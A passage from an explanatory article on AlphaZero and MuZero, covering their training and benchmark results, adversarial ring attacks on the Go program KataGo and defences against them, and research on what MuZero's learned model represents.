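- AlphaZero updates one network continually and always uses the latest version for self-play, without the 400-game test.

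The settings were the same for all three games, apart from the amount of exploration noise. Each search in training used 800 simulations. These were the results of 100-game matches at one minute a move:

| Game | Self-play games in training | Training time | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
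| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program. The training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games.

In chess, AlphaZero's learned network replaced handwritten formulas rather than rollouts. The leading chess programs scored positions with these formulas, and programs that used traditional MCTS were much weaker. The network was far slower than the formulas, so AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

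Silver and colleagues suggest one reason why a learned evaluation works well with MCTS. A network occasionally makes large errors. A search like Stockfish's scores a move by the best line it finds for both sides, so one badly overrated position can determine the score of a whole branch. MCTS averages the values of all the positions it has visited below a move, so errors tend to cancel out. As with rollouts, though, averaging can't remove an error shared by all the positions in a branch.

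AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules in the same way as AlphaGo Zero's, and the network's input and output also depend on them. In chess, the input includes castling rights and counters for repeated positions and for moves without progress. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and AlphaZero uses the rules to exclude the illegal ones. AlphaZero has no handwritten knowledge of good play, but it uses, if anything, more code about the rules than AlphaGo Zero does.

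### Where learned evaluation fails

AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn ladders, the long forced chases that had defeated Crazy Stone. They are among the first things human beginners learn, and Silver and colleagues were surprised that the program understood them only much later in training, though they give no figures. A ladder's outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, and handwritten code had given the 2016 program the answer. KataGo, a strong open-source program from 2019 that trains in AlphaZero's style, went back to a coded ladder feature.

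Researchers later found much worse failures in KataGo by training opponents to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had an attacking program play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

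The first successful attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used in training. A hand-coded restriction on passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained another attacker against the restricted version.

The new attacker leads KataGo to build a large connected ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the threat only one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations a move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, KataGo lost 97% of games. With 10 million, which takes over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

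The attacker loses to human amateurs and took only 14% as much computing to train as KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's search used the exact rules, so it would have removed the ring correctly in any simulation that reached the capture. But the network's probabilities and values determine which lines the search explores. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position leading to its capture, averaging their values reproduces the mistake. More simulations helped, since they sometimes reached the capture in time, but not enough to make KataGo reliable.

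KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 simulations a move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 simulations a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions and added two more. In one, a version of KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

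| Program attacked | Defence | Simulations per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same, with more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same, plus positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained KataGo | Nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
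| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because they involve different attackers with different amounts of training. The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker beat the retrained KataGo in 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Still, each defended program often lost to some new form of the ring attack, and the differences between the forms hardly matter to a human player.

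Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't involve rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but did less well against deeper search. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The network misjudged the consequences of this rule even though KataGo's simulator enforced it during training and one of the network's inputs marks the moves it makes illegal.

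The vision transformer result makes the type of network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program's only opponent plays and evaluates positions exactly as it does. Neither side is likely to build or attack a ring, so the network gets few chances to learn how such fights end. Self-play teaches the network mainly about the kinds of position it produces, whereas rollouts during a match start from whatever position the search has reached, however strange.

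## How MuZero replaced the rules inside the search

AlphaZero's search gets the next position, the legal moves and the end of the game from the rules, while MuZero's gets all three from a neural network trained on the program's own games.

| What the search needs | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Next position | Code updates the board | A dynamics model computes the next hidden state |
| Legal moves | Code lists them at every node | The policy gives other moves almost no probability |
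| End of the game | Code stops the search there and returns the exact score | The search carries on, and the value should stay constant |

The dynamics model is the most important replacement. It takes a hidden state and a move and returns the next hidden state, and the search can apply it repeatedly to look further ahead. A hidden state is an array of numbers that needn't resemble the board. Each node of MuZero's tree holds one in place of the real position used in AlphaZero's.

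MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root, where it receives the list of legal moves from outside. Everywhere else it relies on its network's policy output, which is trained to match the moves that the search favoured in real games. Those moves are always legal, so the probabilities of illegal moves fall close to zero and the selection formula steers the search away from them. After 800 visits to a position, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of less than 0.004, so the search will normally select a legal move with a reasonable record instead.

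MuZero's search also doesn't check whether the game has ended, so it can add moves past the end, and the network has to keep returning the same value. Schrittwieser and colleagues train it to do this by treating final states as absorbing, which means that further moves change nothing. If a line in Go ends in a win and a simulation adds three more moves, the network should still predict a win.

Because of this last change, MuZero's search never gets the true result of a finished game, only the network's estimate.

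### Three functions

The network has three parts, which Schrittwieser and colleagues write as functions:

- The representation function *h* turns recent observations into the first hidden state: *s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)*.
- The dynamics function *g* takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: *rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)*.
- The prediction function *f* takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value: *pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)*.

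The superscript is the number of imagined moves from the current position, so *s³* is the hidden state after three of them. Only *h* receives the real board or screen as input.

In Go and shogi, the input to *h* covers the last eight positions. In chess it covers the last 100, because the network needs a long history to predict draws correctly. For Atari games, *h* receives the last 32 screen images, each 96 × 96 pixels in colour, along with the last 32 actions, since an action doesn't always have a visible effect. It reduces this input of about 1.2 million numbers to a hidden state that is a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers at each point, or 9,216 in total. In board games, the hidden state keeps the dimensions of the board, so for Go it is 19 × 19 × 256, or about 92,000 numbers.

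The program gives *g* the action in the same grid form. A move in Go is a grid of zeros with a 1 where the stone goes, and a pass is all zeros. For board games, *h* and *g* each have 16 residual blocks, the same kind of unit that makes up AlphaZero's network, and *f* adds only a few layers.

The dynamics function is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always lead to the same result. This suits Go, chess and shogi. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games of chance and games with hidden information, such as poker, to later work.

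### One simulation with a learned model

A search starts by running *h* once on the real position, and *f* then gives the initial move probabilities at the root. The simulations follow the same stages as AlphaZero's, but the tree also stores the predicted reward and resulting hidden state for each move.

During selection, the program follows moves it has already tried, so it looks up their stored hidden states without calling a network. When it reaches a move it hasn't tried, it calls *g* to compute the new hidden state and then *f* to get the probabilities and value for that state.

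If a simulation follows three moves already in the tree and then tries a new one, the program reads *s¹*, *s²* and *s³* from storage and computes only *s⁴*. Each simulation therefore calls *g* at most once, however deep it goes, and a search with 800 simulations calls *h* once and *g* at most 800 times. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this takes the same order of computation as AlphaZero's search.

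Atari games required two further changes because they award points during play. First, backup has to include the predicted rewards on the path as well as the value at its end. Each later amount counts for slightly less, by a factor of 0.997 per step. If three moves have predicted rewards of 1, 0 and 2 and the final value is 10, the estimate at the root is

1 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 2 + 0.997³ × 10 = 12.90.

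Second, the selection formula works only if the average values are on a similar scale to the exploration bonus, but Atari scores can be in single digits or above a million. MuZero therefore rescales each value using the lowest and highest values found so far in the tree. If these are 200 and 600, a move with an average of 500 counts as (500 − 200) / (600 − 200) = 0.75. This meant DeepMind didn't have to supply each game's maximum score, which would have been prior knowledge.

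### Training on five moves at a time

As with AlphaZero, the latest version of the network plays games in the real environment using search, and the program stores them. Each record contains the observations, actions and rewards, as well as the search's move probabilities *π* and value for each turn.

A training example is a short stretch of a stored game. In Go, it might start after move 40:

1. The representation function computes *s⁰* from the real positions up to move 40.
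2. The dynamics function runs five times, using moves 41 to 45 as the players actually made them. It gets no further view of the board.
3. The prediction function gives a policy and a value for each of the six hidden states, and training compares them with the records for the same turns.

The policy after three steps should match the search's probabilities after move 43. In board games, the value should match the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so the value target there combines the next ten rewards with the search's value for the position ten steps later, using a discount of 0.997 per step. If the player scores 10 points on the third step and none on the other nine, and the later search value is 100, the target is 0.997² × 10 + 0.997¹⁰ × 100, or about 107.

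With *K* = 5 steps, the loss is

*l = Σ l_p(π_{t+k}, pᵏ) + Σ l_v(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + Σ l_r(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + c · ‖θ‖²*

where *z* is the value target and *u* is the observed reward. The first two sums run from *k* = 0 to *K*, and the third runs from 1 to *K*, because the model predicts no reward until it has made a move. (The 2019 version of the paper started all three sums at 0; Schrittwieser and colleagues changed this in the version that *Nature* published in December 2020.) The last term is the same penalty on large weights that AlphaGo Zero used.

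For board games, the value loss *l_v* is the squared error, and DeepMind leaves out the reward term because the value already predicts the game's result. For Atari, squared errors made training less stable because rewards and values vary so much in size. The network instead predicts a compressed form of each reward and value, close to its square root for most scores, as a set of probabilities over the whole numbers from −300 to 300. For example, a compressed target of 3.7 becomes a probability of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4.

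Training adjusts all three functions together. If the value predicted after move 45 is wrong, the correction passes back through all five uses of *g* and into *h*. The model can therefore learn the effects of a capture without any label marking it. Suppose move 42 removes a group of stones. From move 43 onwards, the recorded searches may favour moves on the newly empty points, and the player who made the capture may win. If the dynamics function does not reflect the capture, the model will tend to predict the search results and the winner wrongly, and training will change the function.

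Under the loss, two quite different hidden states are equally good if they lead to the same predicted policies, values and rewards. The loss doesn't require the network to reconstruct the board or the screen from a hidden state. It also doesn't compare the hidden state that *g* computes after a move with the one that *h* would compute from the real position after the same move. The network can therefore discard details that don't affect its predictions, such as a moving background in a video game.

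### Earlier models that predicted values

Most earlier learned models tried to predict the next screen image, or a compressed state from which a network could reconstruct it. Much of their capacity went into details that did not affect the choice of action. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that in games like Atari's, programs that planned with such models did worse than well-tuned model-free programs, which learn a policy or values directly from play.

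Researchers had already tried training a model only for its value predictions. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, built a network that applies a learned model several times to an internal state and adds up the rewards and values along the way. In one test, the network received a 13 × 13 maze with a starting point and had to predict which cells a fixed policy would visit. Although its training examples showed only completed paths, the network built up its predictions outward from the starting point, often adding several cells in one internal step.

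In another test, the predictron used five frames of simulated pool to predict events such as collisions and balls entering pockets. It was significantly more accurate than ordinary deep networks. Its model didn't take actions as input, so it could predict what would happen under a fixed policy but couldn't compare moves.

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions. Its network has an encoder, a transition function, a reward function and a value output, which is every part of MuZero except the policy. Oh, Singh and Lee argued that planning needs predictions of future rewards and values, and that predicting whole observations is harder, especially when chance is involved.

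Oh and colleagues tested the value prediction network on a grid where it had to collect as many goals as possible within a time limit. In one example with 20 steps, the network planned five steps ahead and collected six goals, the most possible. DQN, a standard model-free program, collected five. The network also beat DQN on several Atari games, even though it looked only a few steps ahead.

Schrittwieser and colleagues call value prediction networks perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. Those networks used a simple lookahead that considered at most four options at each of the first three steps and only the best one after that. MuZero combined a similar learned model with AlphaZero's tree search, added a policy output to guide the search, and used the search results as training targets.

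### Results in board games

DeepMind trained a separate MuZero network for each game, using one million batches of 2,048 examples for each board game. It then rated the programs against AlphaZero, with 800 simulations per move on both sides. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go.

MuZero did this with a smaller network, using 16 residual blocks for each new position in the tree compared with AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the tree may be storing useful computation. AlphaZero's network analyses every position from scratch, while *g* builds on the hidden state of the previous position. The hidden state four moves below the root is the result of one pass through *h* and four through *g*, or 80 blocks. This would explain how a smaller network could do as well, but they didn't test it directly. They report repeated training runs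 only for Atari, so it's unclear whether the small lead in Go would hold up in a second run.

A separate experiment in Go tested more directly whether a learned model can replace the rules. A small error in *g* feeds into the next step, so errors could build up as a search goes deeper. If so, extra thinking time should help MuZero less than AlphaZero. DeepMind trained both programs with searches of about 0.1 seconds, then gave them up to 50 seconds a move.

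MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero with up to about 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long as its training searches. At the speed of those searches, 10 seconds would allow about 80,000 simulations. Some of the move sequences it searched were longer than the five steps in each training example. In the DeepMind blog post *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) report that the program gained more than 1,000 Elo points when its time per move increased from 0.1 to 50 seconds, similar to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional.

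This is good evidence that the model was accurate enough for the positions that mattered to the search. It doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the rules, because the two programs also had different networks. A cleaner comparison would have used MuZero's network in both versions, with one applying *h* to positions generated by the exact rules and the other using *g* to produce the hidden states.

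Schrittwieser and colleagues changed their description of the result between versions of the paper. In 2019, they wrote that MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". In the *Nature* version, they replaced "rules" with "dynamics" and explained that MuZero receives the available actions with each observation, as is standard in this kind of research. The new wording is more accurate, since a list of legal moves is part of the rules. The main results stayed the same, and the blog post still has "without rules" in its title.

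### Results in Atari

DeepMind also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, with 50 simulations per search. DeepMind expressed each score as a percentage, with random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. In *Breakout*, random play scored 1.72, the human 30.47 and MuZero 864, so MuZero's result was (864 − 1.72) / (30.47 − 1.72), or about 2,999%.

| Program | Frames of play per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
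| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | – |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

R2D2 and LASER were the strongest earlier programs by median score at the two scales, and both were model-free. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. The median is a better summary than the mean, which depends heavily on a few games with very high percentages. *Time Pilot*, *Assault* and *Krull* alone account for more than a quarter of MuZero's mean.

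MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. DeepMind designed MuZero Reanalyze to learn from less play, and it used 200 million frames per game, or just over five weeks. It repeats the searches on stored games with the latest network and uses the new results as training targets. These new searches supplied the policy target in 80% of updates, which reduced the need for new games.

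Scores also varied a lot between training runs. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero ten times on each of five games and reported the results in the *Nature* paper's supplement. In *Q\*bert*, the average final score was about 237,000, with a standard deviation of 193,000. MuZero's *Q\*bert* score in the main comparison is 72,276, well below R2D2's 408,850. The table lists a standard error of 27 for MuZero's score, but this measures variation between plays of the game by one trained network, so it greatly understates how much the score could change if DeepMind trained the program again.

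In another experiment, on *Ms. Pac-Man*, DeepMind kept MuZero's network the same size but trained it without search, using Q-learning, a model-free method that estimates the value of each action directly. This version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that search gives the network better training targets. Because DeepMind removed the search and changed the training objective together, the experiment can't establish how much of the gain came from having a model.

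Versions of MuZero that used more simulations per move during training learned *Ms. Pac-Man* faster and reached higher scores. A version with only six simulations per move still learned to play effectively, even though six simulations are too few to cover the game's eight possible actions.

### Why search helped less in Atari

DeepMind tested the trained networks with different numbers of simulations per move and found that more search helped much less in Atari than in Go. The average Atari score rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, twice the number used in training, then levelled off and fell a little with still more. MuZero also played well with only one simulation, when its choice depended on the policy network alone.

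Schrittwieser and colleagues say this is because the learned model is probably less accurate in Atari than in Go. A longer search uses predictions further into the future, where an inaccurate model has had more chances to go wrong. The extra search may then add as much error as information, which would fit the slight decline after 100 simulations.

But the games also differ in how much planning helps. In Go, one precise move several turns ahead can decide the game. In many Atari games, a player who reacts well to the current screen can score highly, so a good policy may leave little for search to improve. Schrittwieser and colleagues make a related point when they compare Go with *Ms. Pac-Man*, suggesting that models help most where success depends on precise planning.

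The published experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. DeepMind compared the learned model with a perfect simulator in Go but reported no such comparison for Atari, although the emulator that runs the games could have served as the simulator. If search with the emulator had kept improving beyond 100 simulations, the likely cause would be model error, whereas if it had levelled off at the same point, the likely cause would be the games themselves.

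### Where MuZero failed

MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the 57 games, listed here with the average scores:

| Game | Random play | Human | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| *Pitfall* | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| *Private Eye* | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| *Solaris* | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
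| *Skiing* | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored no points in any of 1,000 test games. The paper doesn't discuss why, but MuZero probably had no rewards to learn from. The player has to make a long series of correct moves, climbing ladders and avoiding enemies, before earning the first points. If the program never gets that far during training, every reward in its records is zero, and a model that predicts zero everywhere fits the reward and value targets perfectly. Those predictions give the search no basis for choosing one action over another.

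Board games avoid this problem because every finished game has a result, even between two beginners. In self-play, when one side loses, the other wins, so the training data contain both outcomes from the start. A program plays *Montezuma's Revenge* alone, so its early games don't necessarily include any successes.

In a different test in the same paper, games started from positions that human players had reached. MuZero then averaged 57 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 25 for random play and 4,182 for the human. R2D2 and another model-free program, Ape-X, had both scored more than 2,000 from the normal start, so a program could reach the first rewards without a model. MuZero's search could plan only with what its network had learned, and in this game the network had learned almost nothing from its own play about where the points were.

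## What MuZero's learned model represents

MuZero's training only required its model to predict policies, values and rewards accurately. A model can do that and still be wrong about a game's rules, so MuZero did not necessarily learn those of Go, chess and shogi, though people often say it did. To find out what the models contain, researchers have compared them with real simulators and turned their hidden states back into pictures, mostly in small games.

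### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition of what such a model has to get right. It starts from the Bellman operator, a standard calculation that looks one step ahead. Take a policy *π* and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state. The operator returns

*T_π v(s)* = the average of *r + γ · v(s′)*,

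where *r* is the reward for the next action, *s′* is the state that follows and *γ* is the discount. The average covers the actions that *π* might choose and any chance in the environment. A learned model has its own operator, *T̃_π*, with predicted rewards and states in place of real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies *Π* and a set of functions *V* if

*T̃_π v = T_π v* for every *π* in *Π* and every *v* in *V*.

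Adding policies and functions to the sets makes the condition harder to meet. If the sets contain every policy and every function, only a perfect model meets it. If the sets are small, many different models can meet it. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 99 × 100 × 4 = 39,600 free transition probabilities, but one policy and one function give only 100 equations, one per state.

Grimm and colleagues see this looseness as an advantage, since a small model can't represent everything and should use its capacity for the information used in planning. They tested models of limited capacity on two small grid games and on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state.

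In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) simplified the definition so that it needs only a set of policies. A model is properly value equivalent for *Π* if

*ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s)* for every *π* in *Π* and every state *s*,

where *v_π* is the total discounted reward that the policy really earns and *ṽ_π* is the total that it earns in the model. Several different models can meet this condition even when *Π* contains every policy. All of them are good enough for perfect planning, because the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment.

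A model that gives the right value for every policy can still have the wrong rules. Grimm and colleagues tested such a model of a four-room grid that didn't allow diagonal moves. When they followed the environment's best policy in the model, the paths included many diagonal moves. The values were still right because the model's errors balanced out.

### A model that leaves out a key

A made-up game illustrates what can go wrong when the set of policies is too small. The player is in a room with a key and a locked chest, and has three possible actions:

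- Leave, which scores 1 point and ends the game.
- Take the key, which scores nothing.
- Open the chest, which ends the game and scores 10 points with the key or 0 without it.

Suppose the player's usual policy is to leave at once, which scores 1 with or without the key. A model that ignores the key still predicts this policy's value correctly. But it also predicts that opening the chest scores 0 even after the player takes the key, as it did when the player tried it without the key early in training.

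| Plan from the start | Real score | Score in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 1 |
| Open the chest | 0 | 0 |
| Take the key, then leave | 1 | 1 |
| Take the key, then open the chest | 10 | 0 |

The model is properly value equivalent for the usual policy and right about two other plans, but it is wrong about the best one. A search with this model will choose to leave, and more simulations won't help, because every simulation that opens the chest returns 0. If the player then always leaves, the new games contain no information about what the key does.

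Grimm and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If the set leaves out just one policy, and that policy is the only optimal one, a model can meet the condition and still lead the search to a worse policy. In a game this small, a few random moves would reveal the 10 points and training would correct the model, but in Go a program can try only a tiny fraction of the possible plans.

### What MuZero's loss guarantees

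In their 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues suggested that MuZero might outperform earlier programs of its kind because its training covers many policies and functions. In 2021, they analyzed a simplified version of MuZero's loss. They proved that a low loss limits the value error for the policy that plays the training games, but the proof does not cover other policies.

"Proper Value Equivalence" also tested whether training MuZero's model to predict the values of more policies would help. An extra loss term trained the model to predict the values of past versions of the policy, which were stored along with their value functions. Across 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames of play in each, this slightly improved the median score. But the MuZero baseline learned only from its latest games. The original MuZero also trains on stored games from earlier versions of its policy, so it may already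 get some of this benefit.

Even with unlimited data, training can be relied on to find a correct model only if a correct model has the lowest loss. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) call a loss calibrated if minimising it can't select a wrong model when a correct one is available. They found that losses like MuZero's are calibrated for deterministic models but not for stochastic ones, which pick the next state at random from predicted probabilities.

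For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so the action's true value is 7. Training compares the value of a state drawn from the model with the value of the state the player reached. If the model has the right probabilities, the two states differ 42% of the time, and the average squared error is 42. If the model always predicts the state worth 10, it is wrong only 30% of the time, and the average squared error is 30. The loss therefore favours the second model, which values the action at 10.

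Voelcker and colleagues correct this by drawing several states from the model and subtracting the variance of their values from the loss. In tests on 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was almost deterministic. They also tested the correction on seven tasks controlling a simulated humanoid or dog. It clearly improved a MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks.

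MuZero avoids this bias because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the right expected value one step ahead in a random environment. In the example, such a model would predict a state worth 7. So if MuZero's model is inaccurate in a deterministic game, limited data or training is a more likely cause than this flaw in the loss.

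### Testing the model against the real simulator

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate MuZero's models are in three deterministic games: Cart Pole, a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and *Breakout*. The researchers trained many copies of MuZero from different random starting points and saved each one at several stages of training.

| Game | Copies trained | Training steps | Model steps per training example | Length of action sequences tested |
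|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 30 | 100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| Lunar Lander | 30 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 4 |
| *Breakout* | 20 | 500,000 | 5 | 4 |

(The paper's text gives 20 copies for *Breakout*, but its list of settings has only ten random seeds.)

To test a model, He and colleagues started from a state MuZero had reached in its own play. They ran the same sequence of actions in the real simulator and in the learned model, and added up the discounted rewards, real and predicted. The difference between the two totals is the value error. In Cart Pole, the player gets one point for each step the pole stays up. Suppose the pole falls after the player has earned two points, but the model predicts a point on each of four steps. With a discount of 0.997, the real total is 1.997 and the predicted total is 3.982, so the error is 1.985. To test a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the sequences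 the policy would play.

They first tested each model on the policy that had gathered its training data, which should be the easiest case. The errors were close to zero for one or two steps but grew steadily after that, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the one policy covered by Grimm and colleagues' proof.

He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of four or eight actions from each state, or 256 sequences in both Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. They ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to play them. In all three games, the model's error grew as the sequences became less likely. The pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because MuZero's choices became less varied.

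Many of those unlikely sequences are bad play, which a program may not need to evaluate accurately. A third test therefore used policies that MuZero followed at other stages of training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later policies, which were usually better. These errors matter because a search can't find a better policy if the model wrongly gives it a low value. The effect was weaker in *Breakout*, where the test covered only five steps, but extending the test to 50 steps strengthened it in all three games.

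### Planning without the learned policy

He and colleagues next measured how much these errors affect planning. They ran MuZero's search with either the learned model or the real simulator, and with either the learned policy's probabilities or equal probabilities for every action. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value network with random rollouts, which they cut off after 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in *Breakout*.

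With equal probabilities, search using the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than search using the real simulator.

The learned policy made a large difference. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, searching with both the policy and the learned model eventually outperformed the policy alone, though the improvement was much smaller than with the real simulator. In *Breakout*, more simulations helped, but the search never outperformed the policy alone.

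A good policy helps any search, even one that uses the exact rules, by pointing it towards good moves. But that can't fully explain these results, because in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the policy hurt search with the learned model more than search with the simulator, and extra simulations did less to compensate.

He and colleagues point out that the policy steers the search towards action sequences MuZero is likely to play. The model is most accurate for those sequences because they are the most common in its training data. When every action has equal probability, the search spends far more time on unfamiliar sequences, where the model may wrongly predict a high reward.

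A check in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps supports this explanation. With the learned policy, the search stayed closer to the policy's usual moves, and the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller. However, the check covered only one game and one stage of training.

These planning tests are harder than MuZero's normal conditions because they leave out the value network. With its usual search, MuZero did substantially better than its policy alone throughout training in all three games. The value network may account for part of that gain, as He and colleagues point out. They also suggest that the model may help mainly by giving MuZero a more powerful way to compute policies and values, rather than by acting as a simulator that can discover new plans. Their experiments fit this idea but don't test it directly.

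### What the hidden states contain

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the hidden states themselves. They used Cart Pole and Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The real state in Mountain Car is just the car's position and speed, and some of their models had hidden states of only four numbers, which are easy to plot.

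The plots showed that the representation function had largely recovered the two-dimensional space of positions and speeds, but had stretched and bent it. Two states with similar positions and speeds could be far apart if the car needed many moves to get from one to the other. MuZero had therefore learned a good deal about how the car moves, even though its loss had no term for the car's position or speed.

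De Vries and colleagues encoded each real state along a successful run, then encoded only the first state and used the dynamics function to predict the rest. The two paths moved apart and often ended up in different regions of the plot. The predictions could still be right, since two different hidden states can produce the same policy and value, but the network may have to learn the same facts twice, once for each region.

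To see whether this affected play, they let MuZero observe the real state only at intervals, so it had to rely on its model in between. In Mountain Car, every version still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although training had used only three model steps at a time. One version, trained with an extra penalty for differences between the two paths, solved it even with one observation every 200 steps, the full length of a game. These results come from a single run of each version. Across ten runs, the penalty also made MuZero learn Mountain Car faster, but it didn't help in Cart Pole.

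de Vries and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaZero with a perfect model of each task. It solved Cart Pole every time, whereas MuZero succeeded in about 75% of runs. In Mountain Car, both reached the same final score, but AlphaZero learned faster. Even in these simple tasks, learning the model made training slower or less reliable.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied larger games in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, 15 × 15 Gomoku and three Atari games, and added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from a hidden state. They could then apply the dynamics function many times and view the decoded result.

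| Game | Pictures after repeated model steps | Effect of more simulations on play |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | Accurate at first, blurred by 20 steps | Kept improving |
| Gomoku | Accurate at first, blurred by 20 steps | Kept improving |
| *Pong* | Ball and score often blurred | No change, already near-perfect |
| *Breakout* | Paddle and blocks blurred, ball missing even at the start | Declined after thousands of simulations |
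| *Ms. Pac-Man* | Pac-Man and ghosts blurred | Declined after thousands of simulations |

The model's errors generally grew with the number of steps, but more slowly in the board games than in Atari. In some games they eventually levelled off. Errors were larger for positions from early in training, which the final program would rarely reach. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the model is less reliable for unfamiliar play.

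The decoder was trained together with the rest of MuZero, so training favored hidden states that kept enough information to reconstruct the board. The original MuZero had no decoder, so its hidden states may contain less information. Adding the decoder didn't change playing strength much overall, which suggests that the two versions plan in similar ways, though they may still store different information.

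### How search copes with errors

Guei and colleagues suggest that search can tolerate these errors because it averages many values. They compared the values MuZero predicted after several model steps with those it gave after encoding the real positions. In Go, averaging 15 or 30 predictions along a line of play gave a much smaller error than a single prediction, because some were too high and others too low. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at about 0.2. In *Pong*, averaging made little difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction.

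As with rollouts, averaging reduces noise but not bias. Guei and colleagues argue that MCTS can still converge on the best move if the errors below each move average out to zero, but that condition is an assumption based on their plots. Their test also used MuZero's own evaluation of the real position as the correct answer, so it couldn't detect mistakes that also appeared in the learned model's evaluation.

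### Did MuZero learn the rules?

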